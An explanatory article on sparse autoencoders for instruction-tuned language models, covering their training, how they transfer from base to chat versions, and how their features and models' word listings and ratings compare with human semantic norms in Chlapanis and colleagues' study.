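# Sparse autoencoder features and human semantic categories in instruction-tuned language models

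## Sparse autoencoders, word ratings and the terms needed

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and those numbers back into text. Researchers want to know what the numbers stand for, including how they represent the meaning of words. People readily tell apart words for things they can see and touch (*table*), words for feelings (*awe*), words for dealings with others (*friendship*) and words that hardly connect to any particular experience (*availability*). To find out whether a language model has separate internal features for these kinds of meaning, researchers combine sparse autoencoders from machine learning with word norms from psychology. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits a model's internal activity into many thousands of units, nearly all of them inactive at any moment. Word norms are published averages of many people's ratings of words, on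 scales such as how concrete or how social a word is. If a unit is active for words that people rate as social and inactive for the rest, that is some evidence of an internal feature for social meaning.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) made this comparison in *The Grounding Gap*, using the versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters (4B and 12B). Gemma 3 is Google's family of openly released language models. Both versions are instruction-tuned: after pretraining them on a huge body of text, Google trained them further to follow requests in a chat format. A model that has only been pretrained is called the base model. The paper starts from grounded cognition, the theory that words get their meaning from experience. Someone making sense of *art*, for example, may think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. A grounding dimension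 is a kind of experience that can give a word meaning in this way: sensory, motor, internal state, social, or magnitude (space, quantity and time).

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it carries a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer computes updates to this vector and adds them to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The updates come from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one position at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model that *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every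 possible next token, so that position is the natural place to look for the information a model has available just before it produces a word.

Reading a model's units one by one works badly because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in a primer on SAEs in *Position*. The usual explanation is superposition. He and colleagues describe this as the hypothesis that each vector is a sum of independent features. Each feature has its own direction, and the distance the vector extends along that direction gives the feature's strength. Only a few features are active at a time, but the model has more features than the vector has numbers. This is geometrically possible because 4,096 numbers allow only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and the features interfere little with one another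 as long as few are active at once. As a result, every number takes part in many features. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and He and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples to it.

### From a vector to features

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Call the residual-stream vector $x$, with $n$ numbers in it. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, converts $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, one for each unit:

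$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one unit a raw score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from whatever is left:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in the residual stream, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active units, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few units are active. This process determines what each unit responds to, without a predefined list of meanings.

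From here on, a feature means one such unit with its activation value and its direction. It need not match any human concept. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the units "latents" to distinguish them from concepts. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction. They define a concept as a quality that someone can describe in words, and they call a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

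SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The early ones used ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and added a penalty on the total size of the activations (the L1 penalty):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against it. A TopK SAE has no need of the penalty: it keeps the $K$ largest activations, zeroes the others and trains on the reconstruction error alone. JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold $\theta_i$. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged and scores below it become zero. The loss then penalises the number of active units, written $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ and known as L0:

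$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

A count changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient training cannot use it to adjust the thresholds. McDougall and colleagues solve this with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate gradient for the missing one. They also penalize the squared difference between the count and a target, rather than the count itself, so that they can choose the sparsity in advance.

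A toy example with a two-dimensional input and three units shows what these rules do. Let $x = (1.3, 1.6)$, and let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Set the constants to zero and let the encoder's rows equal the directions. The raw scores are then 1.3, 1.6 and $0.6 \times 1.3 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.06$. TopK with $K = 1$ keeps only the third unit, and the decoder returns $2.06 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648)$, with a squared error of 0.0064. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.8 gives the same result. Units 1 and 2 together could rebuild $x$ exactly, but at $\lambda = 0.4$ their L0 loss would be 0.8, compared with 0.4064 for the third unit alone, so training pushes towards using one unit and accepting a small error.

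The L1 penalty also favours the third unit, but it grows with the size of the activation. Lowering that unit's activation from 2.06 to 1.86 raises the squared error to 0.0464 but cuts the penalty from 0.824 to 0.744, so the total loss falls. Active features therefore end up too weak. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) name this bias as a drawback of L1 training. TopK and JumpReLU largely separate deciding whether a unit is active from estimating how strongly, which helps when comparing the strengths with graded human ratings. With TopK, however, a unit can read zero merely because others scored higher, so He and colleagues convert their TopK SAEs to fixed thresholds after training.

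### What a feature leaves out

The reconstruction is never exact. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the SAEs that He and colleagues trained reach an explained variance of about 0.7, which by their definition leaves about 30% of the vector's squared length unexplained. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction holds less information than the original. A missing feature is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information, and Chlapanis and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may include such cases.

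The features an SAE learns also depend on how many the researcher sets it to have. He et al. trained SAEs with about 32,000 and about 128,000 features on the same layer. The larger one has a feature that is active only on text about Brexit, and the closest feature in the smaller one is a general feature for historical movements. So we shouldn't expect a model to have a fixed number of "social" features.

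The labels come afterwards. A researcher, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and describes what they share. When He and colleagues checked some of their features by hand, about 10 per cent showed no discernible pattern. They add a caution that matters a good deal for comparisons with word ratings: this kind of labelling looks only at a feature's strongest activations, and weak ones tend to fit the label less well. A correlation over hundreds of words uses the weak activations as well, so a convincing label is no guarantee of a high correlation. (Some researchers doubt that SAEs find real features of a model at all, and there are control tests for that.)

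### SAEs for instruction-tuned models

Training SAEs is expensive, so most studies use sets released by others. Chlapanis and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced on 19 December 2025. It covers Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Every layer has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The choice of SAEs is widest at four depths, roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through the model, which are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model. At those depths, the residual-stream SAEs are available with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or one million features. On its download page for the instruction-tuned 4B version (*gemma-scope-2-4b-it*), Google recommends one of the two middle widths for most uses, with 30 to 60 features active per token.

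McDougall and colleagues made each chat SAE by training the base model's SAE further on the chat model's activity. This takes less computing than training from scratch, and it makes a base SAE and its chat counterpart directly comparable. For training text, they used user prompts from two open datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with replies generated by the Gemma models. The published quality checks are a weaker guide to the chat SAEs than to the base SAEs, because most of the checks use text like the pretraining data and the interpretability scores come from the 1B base model.

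For many other models, the only available SAEs were trained on the base version, and researchers apply them to the chat version. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers six base models and one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B. Researchers can test whether the substitution works by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measuring how much worse it gets at predicting text. He and colleagues ran this test on the instruction-tuned Llama with their base-trained Llama SAEs, using about 4,000 chat histories. They found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. With a wide SAE at a middle layer, the prediction loss rose by 0.162 in the base model on ordinary text and by 0.090 in the chat model on chats. They think the second increase is smaller because reconstruction errors do less harm in chat tasks, not because the SAE suits the chat model better.

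Results for other model families are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that transfer depends on the model and on the fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that SAE features can change substantially even when the raw vectors barely move. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared its activity before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity stayed at 0.96 or above for the raw residual stream but dropped as low as 0.557 for the SAE features of the same activity, at layer 22 after training on a test of logical inference. Thresholds may explain part of this, since a slight shift in $x$ can push a unit's score across $\theta_i$ and switch the feature on or off. Chopra started from an instruction-tuned model,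 so his figures describe further fine-tuning and not the step from base to chat. They still suggest that an SAE from a slightly different model can misrepresent single features even when the overall reconstruction looks good.

### Text cut into blocks

The text used to train an SAE matters as well as the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models using educational web pages rather than conversations. How the text is divided also matters. A common practice, which Li and colleagues call block training, joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, say 2,048 tokens. One block may contain the end of a recipe and the start of a legal notice. Attention lets every token draw on earlier ones in its block, so the legal notice's vectors contain some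 information from the recipe.

Li and colleagues treat those traces as noise in the training signal. They write the gradient from a block (the adjustment that training makes to the SAE) as the gradient the document would give by itself plus a contamination term. If that term averages out to zero and is unrelated to the clean gradient, the two variances add up, and the ratio of signal to noise becomes

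$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{contamination}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average clean gradient. This is always lower than the ratio without contamination. The derivation applies to base models just as much. What singles out chat models, according to Li and colleagues, is that instruction following depends on exact links between a request and its reply, whereas web text is loose enough to tolerate some stray context. That part of the case is an argument from plausibility.

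Li and colleagues compare three ways of training SAEs on Llama and Qwen chat models: blocks of web-style text, blocks of chat data, and chat data fed in one conversation at a time. The third does best, but the size of the gain depends on which tokens are measured. On special tokens, the markers in a chat template that show where a turn begins or ends, one ReLU SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a base-2 log error of 0.6468 for whole conversations, 5.1985 for web blocks and 1.5093 for chat blocks. The error with whole conversations is therefore about 23 times smaller than with web blocks, but only 1.8 times smaller than with chat blocks, so most of the improvement came from using chat data and much less from keeping conversations whole. Over all tokens the difference can be tiny. In one Llama-3.2-3B comparison, the error was about 2 per cent below that of the better block method. The features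 seemed to improve more. When GPT-4o rated features by their five strongest contexts on the 3B Llama model, it gave a high score to 21.1 per cent of those trained on whole conversations, against 7.0 per cent for web blocks and 10.2 per cent for chat blocks.

The worry is smaller for Gemma Scope 2 than it first appears, because the final training of its chat SAEs used real chat prompts and the models' own replies. The criticism may not apply to Llama Scope either. Li and colleagues count it as block training, but He and colleagues describe cutting each document off at 1,024 tokens and placing a start marker before each one, and they don't mention joining documents. Special tokens still matter, because a chat prompt often ends in one. A researcher who records activity at the last position of such a prompt is reading a feature where a badly matched SAE does worst.

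### Five sets of word ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues use four large databases of human word ratings to choose the 425 nouns for their feature search. These are the Lancaster sensorimotor norms (Lynott et al., 2020), the socialness ratings (Diveica et al., 2023), the Glasgow norms (Scott et al., 2019) and the concreteness ratings (Brysbaert et al., 2014). They test the features against a fifth set of ratings (Troche et al., 2017).

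| Norms | English words | What raters judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | about 40,000 | How strongly they experience the thing through each of six senses (one being interoception, the sense of the body's inner state) and through action with each of five parts of the body | 0 to 5 |
| Diveica | 8,388 | How socially relevant the meaning is, whether through a trait, a role, a behaviour, a place, an institution or a value | 1 to 7 |
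| Glasgow | about 5,500 | Nine qualities, among them arousal (how exciting or calming), valence (how pleasant) and concreteness | 1 to 9 for arousal, valence and dominance, 1 to 7 for the rest |
| Brysbaert | about 40,000 | Whether one can experience the thing directly through the senses or actions, or knows it mainly through other words | 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) |
| Troche | 751, all nouns | How far they relate the word to each of 14 dimensions | 1 to 7 |

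Troche's raters responded to the statement "I relate this word to", completed with one dimension at a time. Five dimensions are sensory (colour, taste or smell, touch, visual form, sound) and one is motor (self-motion). Four concern inner states and evaluation: emotion, polarity, morality and thought. One is social, and the other three are space, quantity and time. Claims about sensory meaning can therefore draw on five scales, but claims about motor or social meaning rest on only one each. "Relate" is also a looser word than the Lancaster norms' "experience", since a person may relate *funeral* to black without thinking that a funeral has a colour.

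### Correlation and the human ceiling

To compare a feature with a scale, researchers line up two columns of numbers, the feature's activation for each word and the average human rating of the same word, and compute Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_w (a_w - \bar{a})(h_w - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_w (a_w - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w (h_w - \bar{h})^2}}$$

Here $a_w$ is the activation for word $w$, $h_w$ is its human rating, and the bars mark averages over all the words. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. It does not depend on the units of measurement, so activations and ratings can be on different scales. Suppose four words have social ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a feature's activations for them are 0, 0, 2 and 6. Then $r = 20/\sqrt{20 \times 24}$, or about 0.91,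 which is high even though the feature does not separate the two least social words.

The human ceiling is the correlation expected between the average ratings of two independent panels of people who rate the same words. It is below 1 because people disagree about words. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that it averages about 0.87 across the 14 dimensions of Troche's ratings, so a model's or a feature's correlation should be compared with that figure rather than with 1. One person's ratings would normally agree less well with a panel's than a second panel's would, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rater.

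## What instruction-tuned models write and rate when given a word

Before searching for features, Chlapanis and colleagues tested how 21 instruction-tuned models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, respond to words in two kinds of task. In property generation, the model lists whatever it associates with the word. In explicit rating, it scores the word on a named scale. Compared with people, the models did badly at property generation and much better at rating, and this contrast led to the search for internal features.

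### Listing what comes to mind

The human answers come from *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* (Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer, 2018), for which 60 volunteers at Ulm University wrote down associations, properties or situations for 296 abstract German nouns. Ten people responded to each noun, giving 3.37 properties on average. Two trained coders sorted the properties by type. For *sympathy*, for example, *hug* is a sensorimotor feature, *friends* a social constellation, *joy* an internal state or emotion, and *sun* an association. Properties that named other abstract concepts, such as *karma*, had their own category, which Harpaintner and colleagues merged with the associations under the name "verbal association".

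The share of sensorimotor properties varied widely between words, from zero for some nouns to 91.6 per cent for others. *Fitness* fell into a group of words with mostly sensorimotor properties, *nightmare* into one where internal states were most common, and *theory* into a small group dominated by verbal associations. A model has to match this variation between words.

Chlapanis and colleagues used English translations of 293 of the nouns. Each model listed exactly four properties per noun in each of ten runs, to match the ten lists per word in the human study. The instruction was close to the German one, but the worked examples differed. The models' prompt used *sympathy* with one property of each main type, while the people in Ulm saw examples such as *hallucination* with "colorful" and "loud". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the properties into the four categories.

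For each word, the researchers computed the share of properties in each of four categories. Within each category, they correlated the model's shares with the human shares across the 293 words, then averaged the four correlations into a score called "mean r". A model can match the overall human proportion of sensorimotor properties and still score zero if it assigns them to the wrong words.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a mean r of 0.375, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.974. Size didn't help. Qwen3 8B scored 0.373, almost the same as a Llama model nearly nine times larger, and Gemma 3 27B came last with 0.196, behind its smaller siblings at 12B (0.292) and 4B (0.270). The overall shares were off as well:

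| | Sensorimotor | Internal state | Social | Verbal association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7% | 32.5% | 7.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.1% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 13.5% | 7.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 47.9% |

These three models write about as many sensorimotor properties as people do, but far fewer about feelings and other inner states, and far more verbal associations. The models' answers also resemble one another much more than they resemble people's. Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the mean r only to 0.391, so the gap does not come from quirks of individual models, which pooling would average out.

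Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, compared human and model associations to emotionally loaded words and found that the models tended to amplify the emotional load. This is compatible with the finding that models produce too few words for internal states, since a model that answers *argument* with *violence* has given an emotionally strong word that doesn't name anyone's inner state.

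### The coders and the ceiling

Sorting properties takes judgement, and two authors who independently labelled 2,077 properties written by frontier models agreed on 68.9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matched the human labels on 67.2 per cent. Many of the errors cancel when the labels are converted to shares per word, and scores based on the human labels differed from scores based on Gemini's by only 0.014 on average. Quirks in Gemini's labelling therefore can't explain the gap. Differences in how research teams label properties might still explain a little of it, because the human profiles keep the labels from the two Ulm coders, who agreed with each other on 76.8 per cent, and nobody from Ulm labelled the models' answers.

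The ceiling of 0.974 also looks too high. Chlapanis and colleagues had no individual answers for this dataset, so they estimated the ceiling from published averages and spreads. For the human data behind their other listing experiment they did have individual answers, with a median of about 30 people per word. They split those people at random into halves 1,000 times and correlated the halves, then used the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for the halves being smaller than the full panel. This gave 0.924. The formula predicts the reliability $r_k$ of a panel $k$ times as large as one with reliability $r$:

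$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Harpaintner's panels had ten people, a third as many. Setting $r = 0.924$ and $k = 1/3$ gives about 0.80. This figure is rough because the words and categories differ, but ten people seem unlikely to produce a steadier profile than thirty. With a ceiling of 0.80, the best model would reach 47 per cent of it instead of 39 per cent, which is still a large shortfall.

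### A guessing game with clues

The other listing experiment follows *Conceptual Structure of Emotions* (Kelly, Kenett and colleagues, 2024), which collected properties from native English speakers for emotion words, other abstract words and concrete words. The task is a game of giving five clues so that a partner can guess the word. The instructions forbid synonyms and listing whatever comes to mind, such as *cat* for *dog*. The categories also differ. They are, roughly, taxonomic (what kind of thing it is), entity (what it is like), situation (when and where it occurs) and introspective (what goes on in the mind).

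On the 235 abstract words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached a mean r of 0.370 against the ceiling of 0.924. Gemma 3 12B came second with 0.357, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.310. This replication removes two doubts about the German one, because it involves no translation and Chlapanis and colleagues could check the coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 47,123 labels from the original study. The coder agreed with 69.2 per cent of them, more than the 64.25 per cent on which Kelly's two coders agreed with each other. But none of the four categories corresponds to verbal association, so the evidence that models write too many verbal associations comes only from the Harpaintner words.

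Models scored between 0.360 and 0.531 on the 119 concrete words, better than on the abstract ones but far below the human ceiling of 0.920. Chlapanis and colleagues use the concrete words as a control and conclude that the gap between models and humans is specific to abstract concepts. That seems too strong, because the gap exists for both kinds of word, though it is wider for abstract ones.

### Longer lists and other instructions

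Chlapanis and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for eight or twelve properties instead of four, to test whether models list easy associations first and would get to internal states if they had more room. Verbal associations became less common, but mostly sensorimotor and social properties replaced them. The share of internal states never rose above 16.6 per cent, about half the human figure. Claude's mean r rose from 0.266 to 0.352 with twelve properties, while the other two models' barely changed.

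Rewording the prompt to ask for moments when the model had personally experienced the word made the match worse for all three models, and Gemini fell from 0.259 to 0.159. Telling the model to write the first things an ordinary person would think of improved the match for Claude (0.343) and Gemini (0.302) but not for GPT-5.4. So part of the gap depends on how a model interprets the request, but most of it remained under every wording tested.

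### Before and after instruction tuning

Training a model to be a helpful assistant might itself push it towards dictionary-like answers. Testing this is awkward because base models don't follow instructions. With the original prompt, more than half of their outputs were not usable lists of four. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore wrote the task as plain text with three completed examples and an unfinished fourth line, which the model continues. Two pairs of models gave usable results:

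| Version and prompt | Gemma 3 4B, mean r | Internal states | Qwen3 8B, mean r | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, chat, one example | 0.270 | 22.7% | 0.373 | 15.9% |
| Tuned, chat, three examples | 0.309 | 20.9% | 0.286 | 17.7% |
| Tuned, plain text, three examples | 0.369 | 17.1% | 0.359 | 17.6% |
| Base, plain text, three examples | 0.411 | 23.9% | 0.453 | 22.5% |

With the same prompt, both base models match people better than their tuned versions do and mention more internal states. But they also write at least as many verbal associations (48.9 per cent for the Qwen base model against 44.0 per cent for the tuned one), so instruction tuning explains at most part of the gap.

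Some of the base models' advantage could come from copying the examples in the prompt more closely. When the researchers chose the two added examples to favour one category, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the tuned models. The prompt's format also matters, since moving the tuned Gemma from chat to plain text, with the same three examples, raised its mean r by 0.060, more than the 0.042 gap between it and the base model.

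*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It uses Psych-201, a large collection of people's responses in psychology experiments, and measures the probability a model gives to each person's actual response. The base versions of Qwen3, Olmo and Llama models predicted these responses better than the post-trained versions did, regardless of model size or type of post-training. This method doesn't require a base model to write a well-formed answer, so it avoids the main weakness of the Gemma and Qwen comparison, but it doesn't test property lists.

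### Rating words on named scales

For the rating task, Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same 21 models to rate the 751 nouns that people had rated in *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness* (Troche, Crutch and Reilly, 2017), using the same 14 dimensions. They averaged each model's ratings over ten runs and correlated the averages with the human ratings on each dimension.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.760 against the human ceiling of about 0.87. Here size does help, and the Gemma 3 family shows where:

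| Dimensions | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | −0.086 | 0.326 | 0.704 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
| Motor | 0.491 | 0.693 | 0.614 | 0.375 | 0.583 |
| Internal | 0.588 | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.717 | 0.787 |
| Social | 0.580 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| Magnitude | 0.391 | 0.554 | 0.606 | 0.580 | 0.628 |
| All 14 | 0.297 | 0.559 | 0.706 | 0.703 | 0.760 |

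Even the smallest Gemma's ratings of social and internal content agree moderately well with human ratings, but its sensory ratings have no useful relation to the human ones. The 12B model's sensory ratings are only weakly related to them. Chlapanis and colleagues later looked for features in these two models and found that some single features follow the human ratings more closely than the model's own answers do.

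Models also differ from one another in how they rate words. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten instruction-tuned open models on 14 word norms. The models' average correlations with people ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. Differences between words on which the models agreed accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in ratings, and individual models' consistent differences from the others on particular words accounted for another 17 per cent. Findings about Gemma's ratings may well not hold for another model family. The average of five sampled ratings also matched people slightly better than a single deterministic answer did, by 0.032, so using only a model's most likely answer understates the match.

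### Are senses and movement harder to learn from text?

In the best-known study of this question, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini 1.0 with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, using 4,442 words for the sensory and motor scales. Agreement was good on qualities such as valence and concreteness, weaker on the senses, and weakest on actions with parts of the body. They also tested whether a model agrees with one person as well as two people agree with each other. For GPT-4, they found no evidence of a shortfall on any of the seven non-sensorimotor scales, on four of the six sensory scales, or on two of the five motor scales. The other three models fell short on every sensory and motor scale.

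The two studies agree on movement. In Chlapanis and colleagues' results, motor ratings stay weak even for large models (Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches only 0.119), although this finding rests on the self-motion scale alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movements, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

Xu and colleagues and Chlapanis and colleagues got different results for the senses. In Chlapanis and colleagues' set, the newer and larger models do better on sensory dimensions than on any others. This is probably partly because Xu and colleagues collected their GPT ratings earlier, in mid-2023. The looser wording of Troche's statements ("relate" instead of "experience") may also contribute. Vision training is a less convincing explanation. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had trained on images, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closest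 to vision, but those two models differ in many other ways, and the text-only Qwen3 8B reached 0.807 on the sensory dimensions. It also scored higher than its vision-trained counterpart on the rating task as a whole, by 0.703 to 0.517.

The wording of a question may affect models' ratings more than it seems. When Xu and colleagues asked the Lancaster question as written, the models kept replying that they have no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) kept the original question. It too found weaker agreement on the senses than on the Glasgow scales, and Gemma 2 9B rated *lemon* 0.01 out of 5 for taste, where people give 4.45. The model probably does hold information connecting lemons with taste, but it could still give that rating if it has learned to deny having experiences.

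Fine-tuning results support the suspicion that a model can have usable information about a word and still rate it poorly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, found that GPT-4o-mini's visual ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, much like the sensory result for Gemma 3 4B. After training on human ratings of 2,358 English words, the model's correlations exceeded 0.8 on seven of eleven sensory and motor scales in a test on English words. Training on Dutch sensory ratings also improved its English ratings, including the motor ones, even though the Dutch training included no motor ratings. This suggests that the training taught the model to use information it already had, but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Training on the same kind of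 knowledge in question-and-answer form hardly improved the ratings, which again shows that performance depends heavily on the form of the task.

### Knowing a dimension and using it

The raw scores for listing and rating aren't comparable, because the rating words include many concrete ones and the Harpaintner words do not. So Chlapanis and colleagues compared the tasks on the 93 words and three categories they share, averaging over all 21 models. Rating scored 0.578, which is 78.4 per cent of its ceiling of 0.738. Listing scored 0.308, which is 31.8 per cent of its ceiling of 0.966. With the lower ceiling of 0.80 for ten people, listing would reach about 39 per cent, still half the figure for rating.

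They conclude that models can recover these dimensions when a question names them but do not draw on them as people do when writing freely. The matched comparison makes this the most natural reading, but it does not establish what happens inside the models. A model asked about emotion could work out its answer from the word and the question together, without having represented *nightmare* as emotional beforehand. A short list of properties also leaves out a great deal, whether a person or a model writes it. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* notes that property lists are not a verbatim readout of what someone's concept contains, and that some parts of a meaning are hard to put into words.

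The problem is clearest in Gemma 3 4B, whose sensory ratings are useless even though the sensorimotor properties it writes agree with people's at 0.279, slightly better than its overall score on that task. Either its internal activity carries little graded information about the senses, or the rating prompt fails to elicit the information it does carry. Both would produce the same poor ratings, so telling them apart requires examining that activity directly.

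## Selecting candidate features from sentences that lead up to a word

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and even the narrowest Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have 16,384 features per layer, so the residual stream alone has more than half a million features to choose from. To narrow the choice, Chlapanis and colleagues first searched for features that are active when the model is about to produce nouns of a certain kind, then compared those features with Troche's human ratings. Candidate features are those that passed the search, before any comparison with the ratings.

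### The nouns

The search needed roughly equal numbers of nouns from four categories. Troche's nouns would have covered all four, but Chlapanis and colleagues reserved them for the test so that they wouldn't find and test features on the same data. The other four databases are also larger, so the researchers could take only the highest-scoring words.

| Category | Nouns | Norms | Score used for selection |
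|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | 110 | Lancaster | Highest of the six sense ratings |
| Internal state | 102 | Glasgow | Arousal plus valence, with valence measured from the midpoint of 5 |
| Social | 102 | Diveica | Socialness |
| Abstract | 112 | Brysbaert | Low concreteness |

These numbers add up to 426, the total in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 425. The researchers set a threshold on each score but did not state the values. They dropped any word that met the thresholds for more than one of the sensorimotor, internal-state and social categories.

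The names of two categories describe their words only loosely. The sensorimotor nouns include ten for each of the eleven Lancaster scales, one of which is interoception, so some of these nouns may be close in meaning to internal states. The internal-state nouns were chosen using ratings of how exciting (arousal) and how pleasant (valence) a word is. A word like *murder* would score high on arousal and far from neutral on valence, although it names an act rather than a feeling.

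### The sentences

For each noun, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten sentences about everyday life that end with it. The prompt asked for sentences that make the last word obvious, like an easy riddle. One sentence for *surprise* describes someone who thinks everyone has forgotten their birthday until people jump out of the dark. It breaks off after "they have planned a".

The prompt also required Gemini to align each sentence with a theme. For sensorimotor nouns, the theme was the particular sense or body part, such as "visual perception". For internal-state and social nouns, it was the noun's category. Abstract nouns had no theme, because there was no kind of experience to name.

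A script then checked that each sentence ended in the intended noun and removed that noun, leaving a word-generation context, a sentence cut off just before the target word. Ten sentences for each of 426 nouns should give 4,260 contexts, but only 3,521 remained, or about eight per noun on average.

### From activations to candidates

Chlapanis and colleagues fed each context to the model and recorded every SAE feature at the last remaining token. For each feature and noun they took the median over that noun's sentences. A feature becomes a candidate for a category if its median is above zero for at least five of the category's nouns:

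$$m_i(w) = \underset{s}{\text{median}}\; f_i(x_{w,s}), \qquad \big|\{w \in c : m_i(w) > 0\}\big| \ge 5$$

Here $x_{w,s}$ is the residual-stream vector at the end of sentence $s$ for noun $w$, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $c$ is the category. An invented feature, with ten sentences for each of six social nouns, shows how this works:

| Noun | Activations, in order of size | Mean | Median | Counts? |
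|---|---|---|---|---|
| neighbour | 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3.6 | 4 | yes |
| teammate | 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 3.6 | 4 | yes |
| committee | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 2.1 | 2 | yes |
| citizen | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1.9 | 2 | yes |
| tenant | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1.4 | 1 | yes |
| gossip | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | 4.0 | 0 | no |

With ten values, the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so it is above zero whenever the feature is active in at least five sentences. *Tenant* only just qualifies. *Gossip* has the highest mean, but that mean comes from a single sentence, so the median is zero. Five nouns have a median above zero, so the feature is a candidate for the social category even if its median is zero for the other 97 social nouns. The size of the medians does not matter at this stage.

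### Why read the model before the word

Chlapanis and colleagues read at this position for two reasons. First, many SAE features do not activate when a model receives a word on its own, whereas a cut-off sentence is ordinary text of the kind an SAE was trained on and avoids the special tokens at the end of a chat prompt. Second, the model is about to predict the next token, so the vector should hold information about the coming noun even though the noun never appears. They used the median so that no single sentence could determine the result.

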